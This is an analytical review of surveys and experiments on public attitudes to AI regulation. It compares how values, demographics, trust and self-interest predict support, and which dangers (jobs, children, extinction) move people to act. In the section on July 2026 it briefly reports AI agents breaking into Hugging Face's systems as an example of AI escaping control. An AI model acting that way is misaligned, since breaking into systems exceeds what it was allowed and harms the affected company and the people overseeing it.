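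Vesely and Kim's study is some of the best evidence so far that people who care more about others tend to be more supportive of AI safety regulation, and it found this association in both countries. In Spain, an increase of one standard deviation in altruism went with about 0.14 points more support on a five-point scale. The study measured altruism with a single question, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But people who like to make a good impression may both claim to be generous and approve of safety, which would make the correlation look stronger. Caution predicted support about as well as altruism did, so a campaigner couldn't use these results to choose between appealing to concern for others and appealing to caution.

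### Cultural values and expected benefit

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) found little sign that people want AI regulated because they expect to lose from it. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, with quotas for age, sex, race and region. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, careful management and government regulation.

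The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions fitted together along paths they chose in advance. They assumed that demographics and four "cultural values" shape people's expectations of benefit, and that all of these shape support. They then removed some of the paths to see how much worse the model did.

The full model explained 47% of the variation in support for using AI and 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. The figure for regulation fell only to 19% without the paths from expected benefit, but to 8% without the paths from cultural values. These differences are approximate because removing a path changes the estimates for the others, but they suggest that people who expect to gain from AI are more eager to use it and about as likely as others to want it regulated.

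The cultural values were individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-scepticism. These differ from the values in Schwartz's circle, so their importance is not necessarily good news for values-based campaigning. Individualists want the government to stay out of people's lives, so they are probably less keen than others on AI being "regulated by the government". Techno-sceptics agreed with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an attitude to AI. Both values could therefore improve the model's predictions a lot, but we could not infer from this whether people who care more about others want AI rules.

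Egalitarianism, which here means wanting greater equality between groups, is probably the closest of the four to Schwartz's universalism. It was associated with more support for using AI, although egalitarians are usually wary of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Views may have changed since 2021, but campaigners shouldn't assume that people who care about equality start out hostile to AI.

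### Experience of AI

Support for regulation does not seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 Georgia Tech master's students, most of whom had worked in technical jobs, just after they finished a course on AI. On a five-point scale, the students supported using AI by 1.17 points more than the public did, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points in their support for government regulation.

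Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who know more about AI are more supportive of regulation, and Navigator Research found that even America's heaviest AI users want more regulation. Similarly, *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that people who felt comfortable with a medical AI tool were more likely to want the FDA to approve it.

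One explanation is that people who use a technology want someone to check it, as passengers want someone to inspect aeroplanes. People who know about and use AI also tend to have more education and higher incomes, so the correlations don't show that using AI makes anyone favour regulation. But they make it unlikely that support will fade as more people use chatbots.

### Age and party

Findings differ more on demographic characteristics, most notably ideology, perhaps partly because the studies used different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no relation between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI. But in an eleven-country survey described by Social Europe (2026), ideology was the strongest individual predictor of how strictly people wanted governments to regulate AI that replaces workers.

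| Survey | What people judged | Older people | Women | People with more education | People on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2018–19 | Strict limits on developing and using AI | More support | More support | No clear difference | – |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, United States, 2021 | Government regulation | Less support | – | – | More support |
| Cremaschi and colleagues, Germany, 2023 | Legal requirements | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference | More support |
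| Vesely and Kim, Spain and Germany, 2023 | Much stricter safety oversight | More support | No clear difference | No clear difference | – |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, 2025 | Whether AI requires regulation | More support | No clear difference | More support | No clear difference |
| Social Europe, eleven countries, 2024–25 | Strictness of rules on AI that replaces workers | – | – | – | More support |

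A question about job losses is likely to divide left and right, who have long argued about how far governments should protect workers from the market but have no such history of arguing about safety tests for powerful computer systems. But the wording of the questions can't be the whole explanation, since Lundgren and Tallberg also found that ideology made no difference to whether people wanted governments or technology firms to develop the rules. They combined answers from seven countries, though, and "left" may mean different things in countries as different as China and Brazil, so the combined result could hide a divide in some of them.

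A group can be less supportive of regulation in a regression and still favor it by a large majority, which matters for campaigners. In the German network, 94% of people who intended to vote for the left wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 88% of those who intended to vote for the right. The lowest figure, 84%, was for a mixed group that included non-voters.

Age differences are more consistent. In Vesely and Kim's surveys, average support for stricter oversight rose from 3.58 among Spaniards under 30 to 4.09 among those over 60, and from 3.49 to 4.03 in Germany. These gaps of about half a point on a five-point scale are among the larger differences between groups. The American survey of 2021 found the opposite, perhaps because its model compared people with equal levels of techno-scepticism. If older people want rules because new technology makes them uneasy, this comparison would remove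 much of their extra support. Older Americans may also have disliked the survey's mention of the government.

### Trust affects who people want in charge

Trust seems to affect who people want in charge more than whether they want rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in technology firms nor in government predicted support for regulation. Opposite effects could be cancelling out. One person who distrusts the government may want it kept away from AI, while another who distrusts every powerful institution, including AI companies, may want them all watched.

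*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Respondents rated how important it is that a responsible body monitors and oversees the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated it at least six out of ten, including 48% who rated it ten. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the American government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

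The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising, because 72% of the sample had scored American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share had scored their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

People who cared most about monitoring were especially likely to favor international bodies. For each extra point in how important they rated it, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%. The odds of choosing the American government rose by about 12%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. (These percentages come from exponentiating the published regression coefficients, 0.208, 0.111 and −0.097.) Men's odds of trusting private firms were about 2.6 times as high as women's.

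Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, which may be right for many people, but someone who distrusts every institution on the list would also choose it. Undecided people might welcome a campaign for a new federal AI agency, while distrustful people would want to know who controls it. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of polls in America and Britain, lends some support to the distrust interpretation. It reports that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own.

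The question was also about who should run advanced AI, which isn't the same as who should regulate it. Someone could want a company to operate a model and a government to inspect the company. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed people in 25 countries about regulation itself and found that more of them trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

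### Self-interest, fairness or both?

The eleven-country survey reveals more about motives because it varied what happens when AI replaces workers. It covered 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Social Europe gives two dates for the fieldwork, spring 2024 and "between 2024 and 2025", both before the incidents and warnings of 2026. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

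People also said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work in three situations: firms cut jobs without making more profit, firms cut jobs and make more profit, or job losses come with new jobs. Demand for strict regulation was highest when profits did not rise, lower when they did, and lowest when new jobs were created. New jobs reduced demand for regulation across the whole political spectrum. Everyone except the left then wanted less than "moderate" regulation on average, and the left's average was close to moderate. Radical-right voters responded to the employment effects about as much as anyone else.

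Social Europe concludes that people care about how the gains and losses from AI are distributed. The result for new jobs fits this conclusion, but the result for profits fits less well. People wanted stricter rules when nobody profited from the job losses than when firms did, and the reverse should have been true if they mainly resented owners getting rich at workers' expense. People seem instead to have considered whether the losses brought any benefit, and to have counted profit as a benefit, though a smaller one than new jobs.

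Fairness may still play a part, since people may think workers deserve something in return for what they lose. But self-interest predicts the same preference for new jobs, because people might get one themselves. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling some people that the new jobs will go to workers in their own occupation, and others that the jobs will go to strangers in a distant region. Only the first message should reassure self-interested people.

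Other studies find little sign of narrow self-interest. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference in support between occupations. In New Zealand, people who felt insecure in their jobs were not significantly more in favour of strict regulation. Vesely and Kim found no clear relation between people expecting AI to make them richer or poorer and their support for safety oversight. Those who expected AI to replace more workers in their own occupation were less supportive, with a coefficient of −0.11 in Germany and a weaker, borderline result in Spain.

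Vesely and Kim suggest that workers may think safety rules will make firms more confident about adopting AI, or may prefer laws that deal directly with job losses. If either explanation is right, an AI-safety group can't assume that a worker who fears for her job will see safety testing as the solution.

However, some evidence points to people's own circumstances. New Zealanders in poorer neighbourhoods were more supportive of strict regulation (0.059), an effect about as large as that of agreeableness. In the eleven-country survey, demand for strict workplace rules tended to be lower in Denmark and Norway, and Social Europe suggests that generous unemployment insurance may make people more willing to accept looser rules. But a safety net would reassure people worried about their neighbours as well as those worried about themselves. Overall, the evidence suggests a general concern for workers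 and society more than a calculation of personal gain, though it can't rule out either.

### The missing test of Schwartz's values

No published study appears to have used Schwartz's ten values to predict support for AI regulation. This is a big gap in the evidence for the theory that appealing to self-transcendence values can win support for AI rules.

Several studies relate people's values to whether they like or accept AI, rather than to whether they want it regulated. In their German survey, Kero and colleagues also found that people who value power and self-direction were more positive about AI, and they didn't report universalism or benevolence among the values that separated its supporters from its critics. *AI-related attitude segments in Hungary*, based on 415 people surveyed in autumn 2024, found instead that universalism was a core value of those with positive attitudes, and that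 self-direction was prominent among those with negative ones. A survey of 200 researchers in China and Germany also used Schwartz's questionnaire to study acceptance of AI.

A much larger analysis suggests that such results may depend on who is asked. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries in *Conditional Values*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Optimism about science was the best predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity. When they sorted people into eleven groups by broader values, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62%, so most of the disagreement was within the groups. Secular reasoning was associated with a more favourable view in one group and possibly with a less favourable view in another.

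None of this can replace a direct test of views on regulation. The Georgia Tech students, for example, liked AI far more than the public did but wanted about as much of it regulated as the public did.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. The European Social Survey has included Schwartz's 21 portraits alongside questions about particular policies, and *Basic Human Values and Attitudes Towards a Universal Basic Income in Europe* (2021) used the survey's data to show that people who value universalism are more likely to support a basic income. Researchers could do the same with questions about AI regulation, with the usual correction for differences in how people use the answer scale and some forced-choice questions.

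Researchers should score universalism and benevolence separately, because a combined score could hide a real link between universalism and support for AI rules. Nezlek's *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* describes an analysis of European data in which universalism was associated with favourable attitudes to refugees, climate policy and income equality, while benevolence was either unrelated or negatively related to these attitudes.

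The analysis would have to cover the whole circle of values, including security, since support might come from a wish for order. It should also report results with and without controlling for perceived risk. If caring about others makes people notice the dangers of AI and so want rules, controlling for perceived risk would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. A sample of about 800 would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, but comparing parties or countries would take several times as many people.

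The results for altruism give some idea of what to expect for universalism. If universalism has a similar coefficient, 0.12, and 62% of people support stricter oversight, then support would be about 66% among people one standard deviation above average on universalism and about 57% among those one standard deviation below.

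## Which dangers move people to act, and do worries compete?

Campaigners for AI rules disagree about which danger to raise first. PauseAI, an international campaign group founded in 2023, leads with extinction and demands a worldwide pause in developing more powerful models. According to PauseAI's *Protest London Feb 2026*, Pull the Plug, a British group that helped it organise a march through London in February 2026, concentrates on harm from current AI products. Other campaigners would start with jobs, children or local data centres, and hardly mention extinction even if it worries them most.

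### The case for leading with extinction

An extinction message fits what these campaigners want. Someone who joins because she fears losing control of AI will want limits on the most powerful systems, and she won't lose interest when the government sets an age limit for chatbots. Someone who joins to protect children might lose interest at that point.

Such a campaign may also need fewer people. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a focused group of supporters has to exist before a political opportunity arrives, or nobody will be ready to use it. In the invented constituency of 10,000 voters, suppose 5,000 people like a message about jobs and 40 of them write to their representative. If only 100 people respond to a message about extinction but 50 of them write, the less popular message produces more letters.

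It is less clear whether the risk of extinction motivates enough people to become committed. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months, and predicts that concern will spread as AI becomes more capable. The London march drew about 300 people at its peak. At the same growth rate, attendance would reach 10,000 in about three years. But growth from a few dozen people to a few hundred is weak evidence that the doubling will continue.

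Warnings about extinction have had some success with politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*.

The technology founder who wrote the essay calls such efforts critical but thinks extinction is the wrong subject for winning over the public. Persuading a politician in a meeting is a different task from getting thousands of voters to write to one.

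### The case for near harms, and what it may leave out

The essay argues that lobbyists get their way while an issue is technical and obscure, and lose much of their advantage once voters care about it. Voters care most about harms close to them, so campaigns should start with those. It compares the 300 people at the London march with the 1,800 or more who signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which stopped the project.

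This comparison is weaker than it looks because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also reports that the marchers included illustrators worried about their work and people worried about data centres, so the turnout doesn't measure worry about extinction alone.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that anger about near-term harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and transparency rules. Governments could then use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They take environmental policy as their model, which brought together concerns as different as air quality, biodiversity and energy security. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI.

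A near-harm campaign could succeed and still leave the largest risks in place. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it could end with parental controls or content warnings, which calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to inspect AI systems. Even a testing law might not help, because it could require a developer to check how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager but not whether the model can break into computer systems. Testing before release also wouldn't prevent harm from a model that its developer is still using internally.

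California passed separate laws for the two kinds of danger in 2025. One covers companion chatbots, and the other requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The chatbot law could not have replaced the other law, but passing it evidently didn't stop legislators from addressing both dangers.

*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a more hopeful example. Public pressure grew after the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father spoke out about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm promoted. The resulting law covers much more than the original problem, and ministers have kept extending it, though mainly to other online harms. The essay concedes that the overlap with rules for the most powerful AI is its least proven claim. An AI-safety group that campaigns on children would be safer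 demanding audits that cover both harms to children and dangers from the most powerful AI from the start than hoping to add the second later.

### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which dangers people respond to. They recruited respondents through online panels, with demographic quotas, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.

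The survey was designed to find the messages most likely to make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used MaxDiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from a small set. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly selected messages.

| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Did especially well with over-65s who have adult children |
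| Children | High, with little difference between messages | Did especially well with the same older group and with women; second among non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | Did best with people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth among people aged 18 to 24 |

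According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the results show that it did not come last among the youngest adults. It still did poorly in almost every group.

The number of times each message appears follows from the design:

1,063 people × 15 choices × 4 messages ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3,543 appearances per message

A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

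Suppose a message is shown 3,543 times, and people pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about +0.17. If everyone chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst about 886 times each, for a score of zero. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to +1, for one always picked as best.

### Why the winner may not move anyone

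Every choice produces one best message and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages balance out around zero, however good or bad the messages are. A town where half the people would sign a petition after reading any of the messages would produce the same ranking as a town where nobody would sign, if people in both found the jobs messages a little more compelling than the rest. A low score also doesn't show that a message puts people off. To learn that, researchers would need a control group that saw no message.

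People also misjudge what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of nearby floods worked better.

Focus groups give a particular reason to doubt the result for jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People can therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling and still respond by retraining rather than by acting politically.

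Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can also change a theme's result. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

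An average is also a poor guide for a campaign that needs a committed minority, because in this test someone who would spend every weekend campaigning against extinction counts the same as someone who mildly prefers a different slogan.

### Fear of death, or doubt?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of the three applies to AI, and the research they cite only partly supports these explanations.

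Their first explanation is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. They infer that people will dismiss a message about everyone dying. But one study they cite, from 1989, is about how people react to those who break or uphold cultural values, and another is about brands. Neither concerns warnings that people could act on. Someone whose view of the world includes protecting future generations might also defend it by joining a campaign.

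The theory also fits the paper's own evidence badly. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death too, but messages about them ranked in the middle. The paper cites *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as an example of successful public persuasion. Its explanation is that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but then the trouble with AI extinction is that people can't picture it, which has little to do with fear of death.

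Experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth, so another explanation is that they don't see how quickly AI could become dangerous. But this bias doesn't easily explain why job loss ranked first, since it should also make people underestimate how quickly AI could take their jobs.

The self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself, is the most plausible of the three. It would help explain why a threat to one's job is more compelling than a takeover by machines. However, the research is about memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it. The effect also doesn't explain why people without children ranked the messages about children second, since they seem to have been responding to a danger to others.

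A simpler explanation is that many people doubt AI will cause extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics. Most people already believe AI threatens jobs, so a campaign about jobs doesn't have to convince them of the danger first, as a campaign about extinction does.

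Indifference to extinction itself seems a less likely reason. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports that, across five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century. But convincing people that the danger is real may not be enough, since voters in The Argument's poll who expected AI to cause extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank AI among their top two issues.

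### The people Seismic would approach first

The Seismic Foundation also tried to identify who would be easiest to mobilise. In June 2025, it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each of 15 opposed pairs. The researchers combined related answers into broader measures, then used a clustering algorithm to sort people into 20 groups with similar views. From these they selected five groups that were more inclined to take civic action and were also more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work.

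Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost all of their job. "World Guardians", who number about 31 million, are generally richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Sixty per cent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

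The World Guardians would suit a campaign based on universalism, because they worry about strangers, the climate and people not yet born. They are also evidence against the idea that people engage only with threats to themselves. But Seismic didn't measure Schwartz's values, so these worries only suggest that the group holds universalist values. The researchers also selected these groups partly for their civic activity, so the fact that they are active doesn't show whether a message about AI would make them more active.

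### Different lists, different winners

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw the concerns one at a time in random order, and about half of the participants read longer descriptions with examples.

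People were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence, which the study defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially every domain, ranked below these four. Average concern was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every item, including superintelligence, except the possibility that AI itself might suffer.

Jobs ranked first among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested but fourth on Clearer Thinking's list, at least partly because the lists were different. Clearer Thinking's top three concerns weren't among the six themes, and Clearer Thinking left out the environment and children's access to inappropriate content. We therefore can't tell from either study which danger worries Americans most.

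Clearer Thinking also asked people how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Forty-three per cent were more concerned about society, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. This is evidence against the view that messages must be personal, though people may worry about society but act only on worries about their own lives.

Which danger a group emphasizes may affect which party's voters respond. Conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but not about the other 14 concerns. A group that wants support from both parties has some reason not to open with inequality or bias.

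*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports a randomised trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

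This is better evidence about mobilisation than the American ranking, and extinction ranks last in both. But the scores are an index, which could make the gap look enormous even if average willingness were 3.4 out of 7 for extinction and 3.8 for the environment. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or that environmental harm would move seven times as many. The essay gives only one signing rate for all participants, so we can't tell whether extinction produced fewer signatures.

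Group size also limits how small a difference the trial could detect. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups per country. If the British trial followed that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may help explain another of the lab's findings, reported by Transformer, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A weapon can frighten people without making them angry at anyone in particular, so they may see the threat without acting on it.

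People were also more likely to act out of concern for others, especially those they felt responsible for. In Schwartz's terms, this is closer to benevolence than to universalism, which suggests that an appeal to care might work better if it is about a particular group of people than about humanity as a whole. However, environmental harm came first, which fits universalism better.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

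Some critics object that extinction messages draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, groups that campaign on extinction compete for attention with groups that campaign on discrimination, even when both want similar rules.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

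Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. Throughout, people were much more concerned about immediate risks. The samples were large enough that the experiments would probably have detected a substantial drop in concern about immediate risks after people read a few headlines, but they can't show what years of news coverage might do.

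Clearer Thinking's results also suggest that worries can coexist. People who were more concerned about one danger tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. Some of this correlation may come from people who rate everything highly, a habit Schwartz corrects for when measuring values. Worries seem to compete mostly when people have to choose in a survey, by picking the best of four messages or the two most important issues.

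Governments and campaign groups do have to choose which dangers to work on, because their time and money are limited. A minister can worry about both discrimination and extinction but may have time for only one AI bill this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

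*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for this wider version of the objection. Attention to immediate harms hadn't fallen as discussion of existential risk increased, and in some cases it had grown. That counts against the strongest claims of distraction, but attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings give people campaigning on near-term harms a reason to tolerate extinction campaigns, but they don't show that extinction campaigns work. A message that doesn't distract people from other harms may still fail to recruit them. Suppose that 1,000 people see a headline about extinction and another 1,000 don't. In the first group, 30 more people worry about catastrophe. The same number in each group worry about discrimination, and five people in each write to their representative. The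 headline hasn't drawn concern away from discrimination, but it hasn't led more people to act either.

### After the break-ins of July 2026

All of these tests took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and news can change which dangers people respond to. During Social Change Lab's trial, the researchers noticed more anger about child safety in the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to make sexual images of real people. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches about AI and suicide jumped when the press reported particular deaths.

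People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Extinction messages may have done badly because people had no example of AI escaping control. The break-ins gave them one, so messages about losing control may now do better than they did in October 2025. Before the break-ins, Trippenbach and colleagues described concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall that others attribute to Seismic's data.

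There is little sign that the ranking of public worries about AI has completely reversed. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, human misuse of AI still worried more people than autonomous agents did. Worries about jobs and children could easily remain ahead too.

But the break-ins make the choice between extinction and near-term harms less sharp, because a campaigner can now talk about losing control of AI by describing something that happened to a real company, without asking anyone to imagine the end of humanity. The rules that would follow from this message, such as tests of whether agents stay within their limits, are also closer to what AI-safety groups want than an age limit for chatbots. Researchers could compare the message with ones about jobs and children by showing each to a random group, showing nothing to another, and counting how many people in each group write to their representative.

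## Can an appeal to shared values carry support from one cause to another?

Every message in those tests was about AI. Supporters of values-based campaigning make the bolder claim that a message about woodland, or about the rights of disabled people, can make readers more willing to help causes it doesn't mention. Crompton and colleagues write that concern for others "isn't a finite resource that depletes with use".

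### From one leaflet to every good cause

People call this theory Common Cause, after the network of campaigners that developed it. It has four steps:

1. A message brings a value to mind. Someone who reads a disability charity's leaflet about equal treatment starts thinking about equality.
2. The effect spreads around Schwartz's circle of values. The reader also gives more weight to neighbouring values, such as protecting nature (spillover, or "bleed-over"), and less to opposed ones, such as wealth and status (the see-saw effect).
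3. Repetition makes the change last. Crompton and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Sandel, who compares altruism and civic spirit to muscles that grow stronger with exercise.
4. The reader becomes readier to support causes that the leaflet never named, because she now cares more about the values behind them.

The see-saw effect would also let charities harm one another. If talk of money weakens compassion, a conservation charity that advertises the financial value of forests also makes it harder for disability charities to win support. Crompton and colleagues suggest that charities could promise one another not to use such appeals. Common Cause Australia, a network that promotes the same ideas, calls appeals to fear, ego and status "dangerous and misguided", according to Climate College's *Science & Pretzels*. An AI-safety group that took this advice literally would have trouble explaining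 the risks it worries about, because describing them can appeal to fear.

Any of the steps could fail even if the others work. The reader might think about equality for a minute without coming to care more about nature. Or she might come to care more about everyone but not see how that relates to outside audits of AI models.

### Students who ranked their values twice

Much of the evidence for the second step comes from students at Cardiff University. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues first asked 175 of them to rank 16 values by importance. They then showed most of the students an invented ranking, presented as their fellow students' own, with one group of values at the top, such as loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. The students explained in writing why their peers cared about these values, then ranked 16 other values.

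The second rankings fitted the circle well. Students who had seen self-transcendence values at the top later ranked other values of this kind, such as forgiveness and social justice, 2.34 places higher than they had ranked the first set. They ranked self-enhancement values, such as wealth and authority, 2.60 places lower. Openness and conservation values hardly moved. In a control group that had studied a passage about memory, none of the four kinds of values moved much.

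A ranking, however, has a see-saw built into it. Sixteen ranks always add up to the same total, so nobody can move one value up without moving another down. The average changes for the four groups of values therefore have to cancel out, as they do here apart from rounding:

2.34 − 2.60 − 0.13 + 0.38 ≈ 0

The students had to lower something to make room for forgiveness and social justice. Their choice to lower wealth and authority but not creativity and obedience is informative, as Maio and colleagues point out in their defence. But to find out whether caring more about equality makes people care less about wealth, researchers would have to let people rate each value separately, so that they could raise one without lowering the other.

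The procedure was also much more forceful than a leaflet. The students learned what their peers supposedly believed and had to justify those beliefs in writing, so some may simply have conformed to their peers.

The same experiment gives some reason to doubt the warning about fear. Students who saw conservation values on top did not rank self-transcendence values any lower, as the circle predicts, because the two groups are not opposites. Security is a conservation value, so a message about safety shouldn't weaken compassion. This evidence is indirect, since most of the conservation values in the experiment were about tradition, politeness and obedience rather than security.

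### From words to behaviour

Maio and colleagues also tested whether values affect what people do. They used priming, which exposes people to certain words or ideas in one task to see whether this influences a later, apparently unrelated task. In one experiment, 112 students sorted and memorised words about achievement ("ambitious", "successful"), words about benevolence ("forgiving", "helpful") or the names of foods. They then had five minutes to find words in a puzzle. Afterwards, the experimenter said he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in future research without pay, for anything from 10 minutes to two hours.

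| Words the students had sorted | Puzzle score, compared with the food group | Time volunteered, compared with the food group |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.88 standard deviations higher | 0.60 lower |
| Benevolence | 0.37 lower (p = 0.07) | 0.98 higher |

This is the see-saw effect in behaviour, and comparison with the food group shows both the rise and the fall. One of the four differences falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Maio and colleagues call it marginal, but the Common Cause Foundation calls it significant in its summary of the experiment.

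The size of the effects is a bigger worry than that slip. If sorting a few kind words could raise volunteering by nearly a standard deviation, charities would have no trouble finding volunteers. Psychologists have become much more sceptical of priming since 2009, because several well-known experiments, including some with reminders of money, failed to replicate in other laboratories. Those failures are a good reason not to base a campaign strategy on one experiment with about 36 students per group, though they don't prove the Cardiff results wrong. In two of the Cardiff team's other experiments, on tidiness and curiosity, students who saw value words did not differ significantly from the control group, although the groups primed with opposed values differed from each other.

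Even if the results are sound, they show benevolent words leading to a benevolent act, not a message about one cause helping another. An American experiment by Sheldon, Nichols and Kasser (2011) is closer to a test of that. According to Crompton and colleagues, it brought self-transcendence and similar values to people's minds without mentioning the environment, and these people became more supportive of environmental policies. Resilience describes what seems to be the same experiment, in which college students thought about times when the United States had stood up for freedom, family and generosity, and later favoured policies such as public transport and smaller homes.

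That looks like spillover from general values to a particular cause, but a charity usually has to talk about its own work. Evans, Maio and colleagues (2013) used texts about an environmental behaviour, which are more like a charity's messages. However, Crompton and colleagues note that the 2013 study didn't test whether the effect reached a different kind of cause.

### How long would it last?

The third step, from a passing thought to a lasting change, has the least evidence. Crompton and colleagues cite two studies for it, one of them on law students. Legal education lasts for years and changes a student's friends, habits and prospects, whereas a supporter may spend half a minute reading a leaflet.

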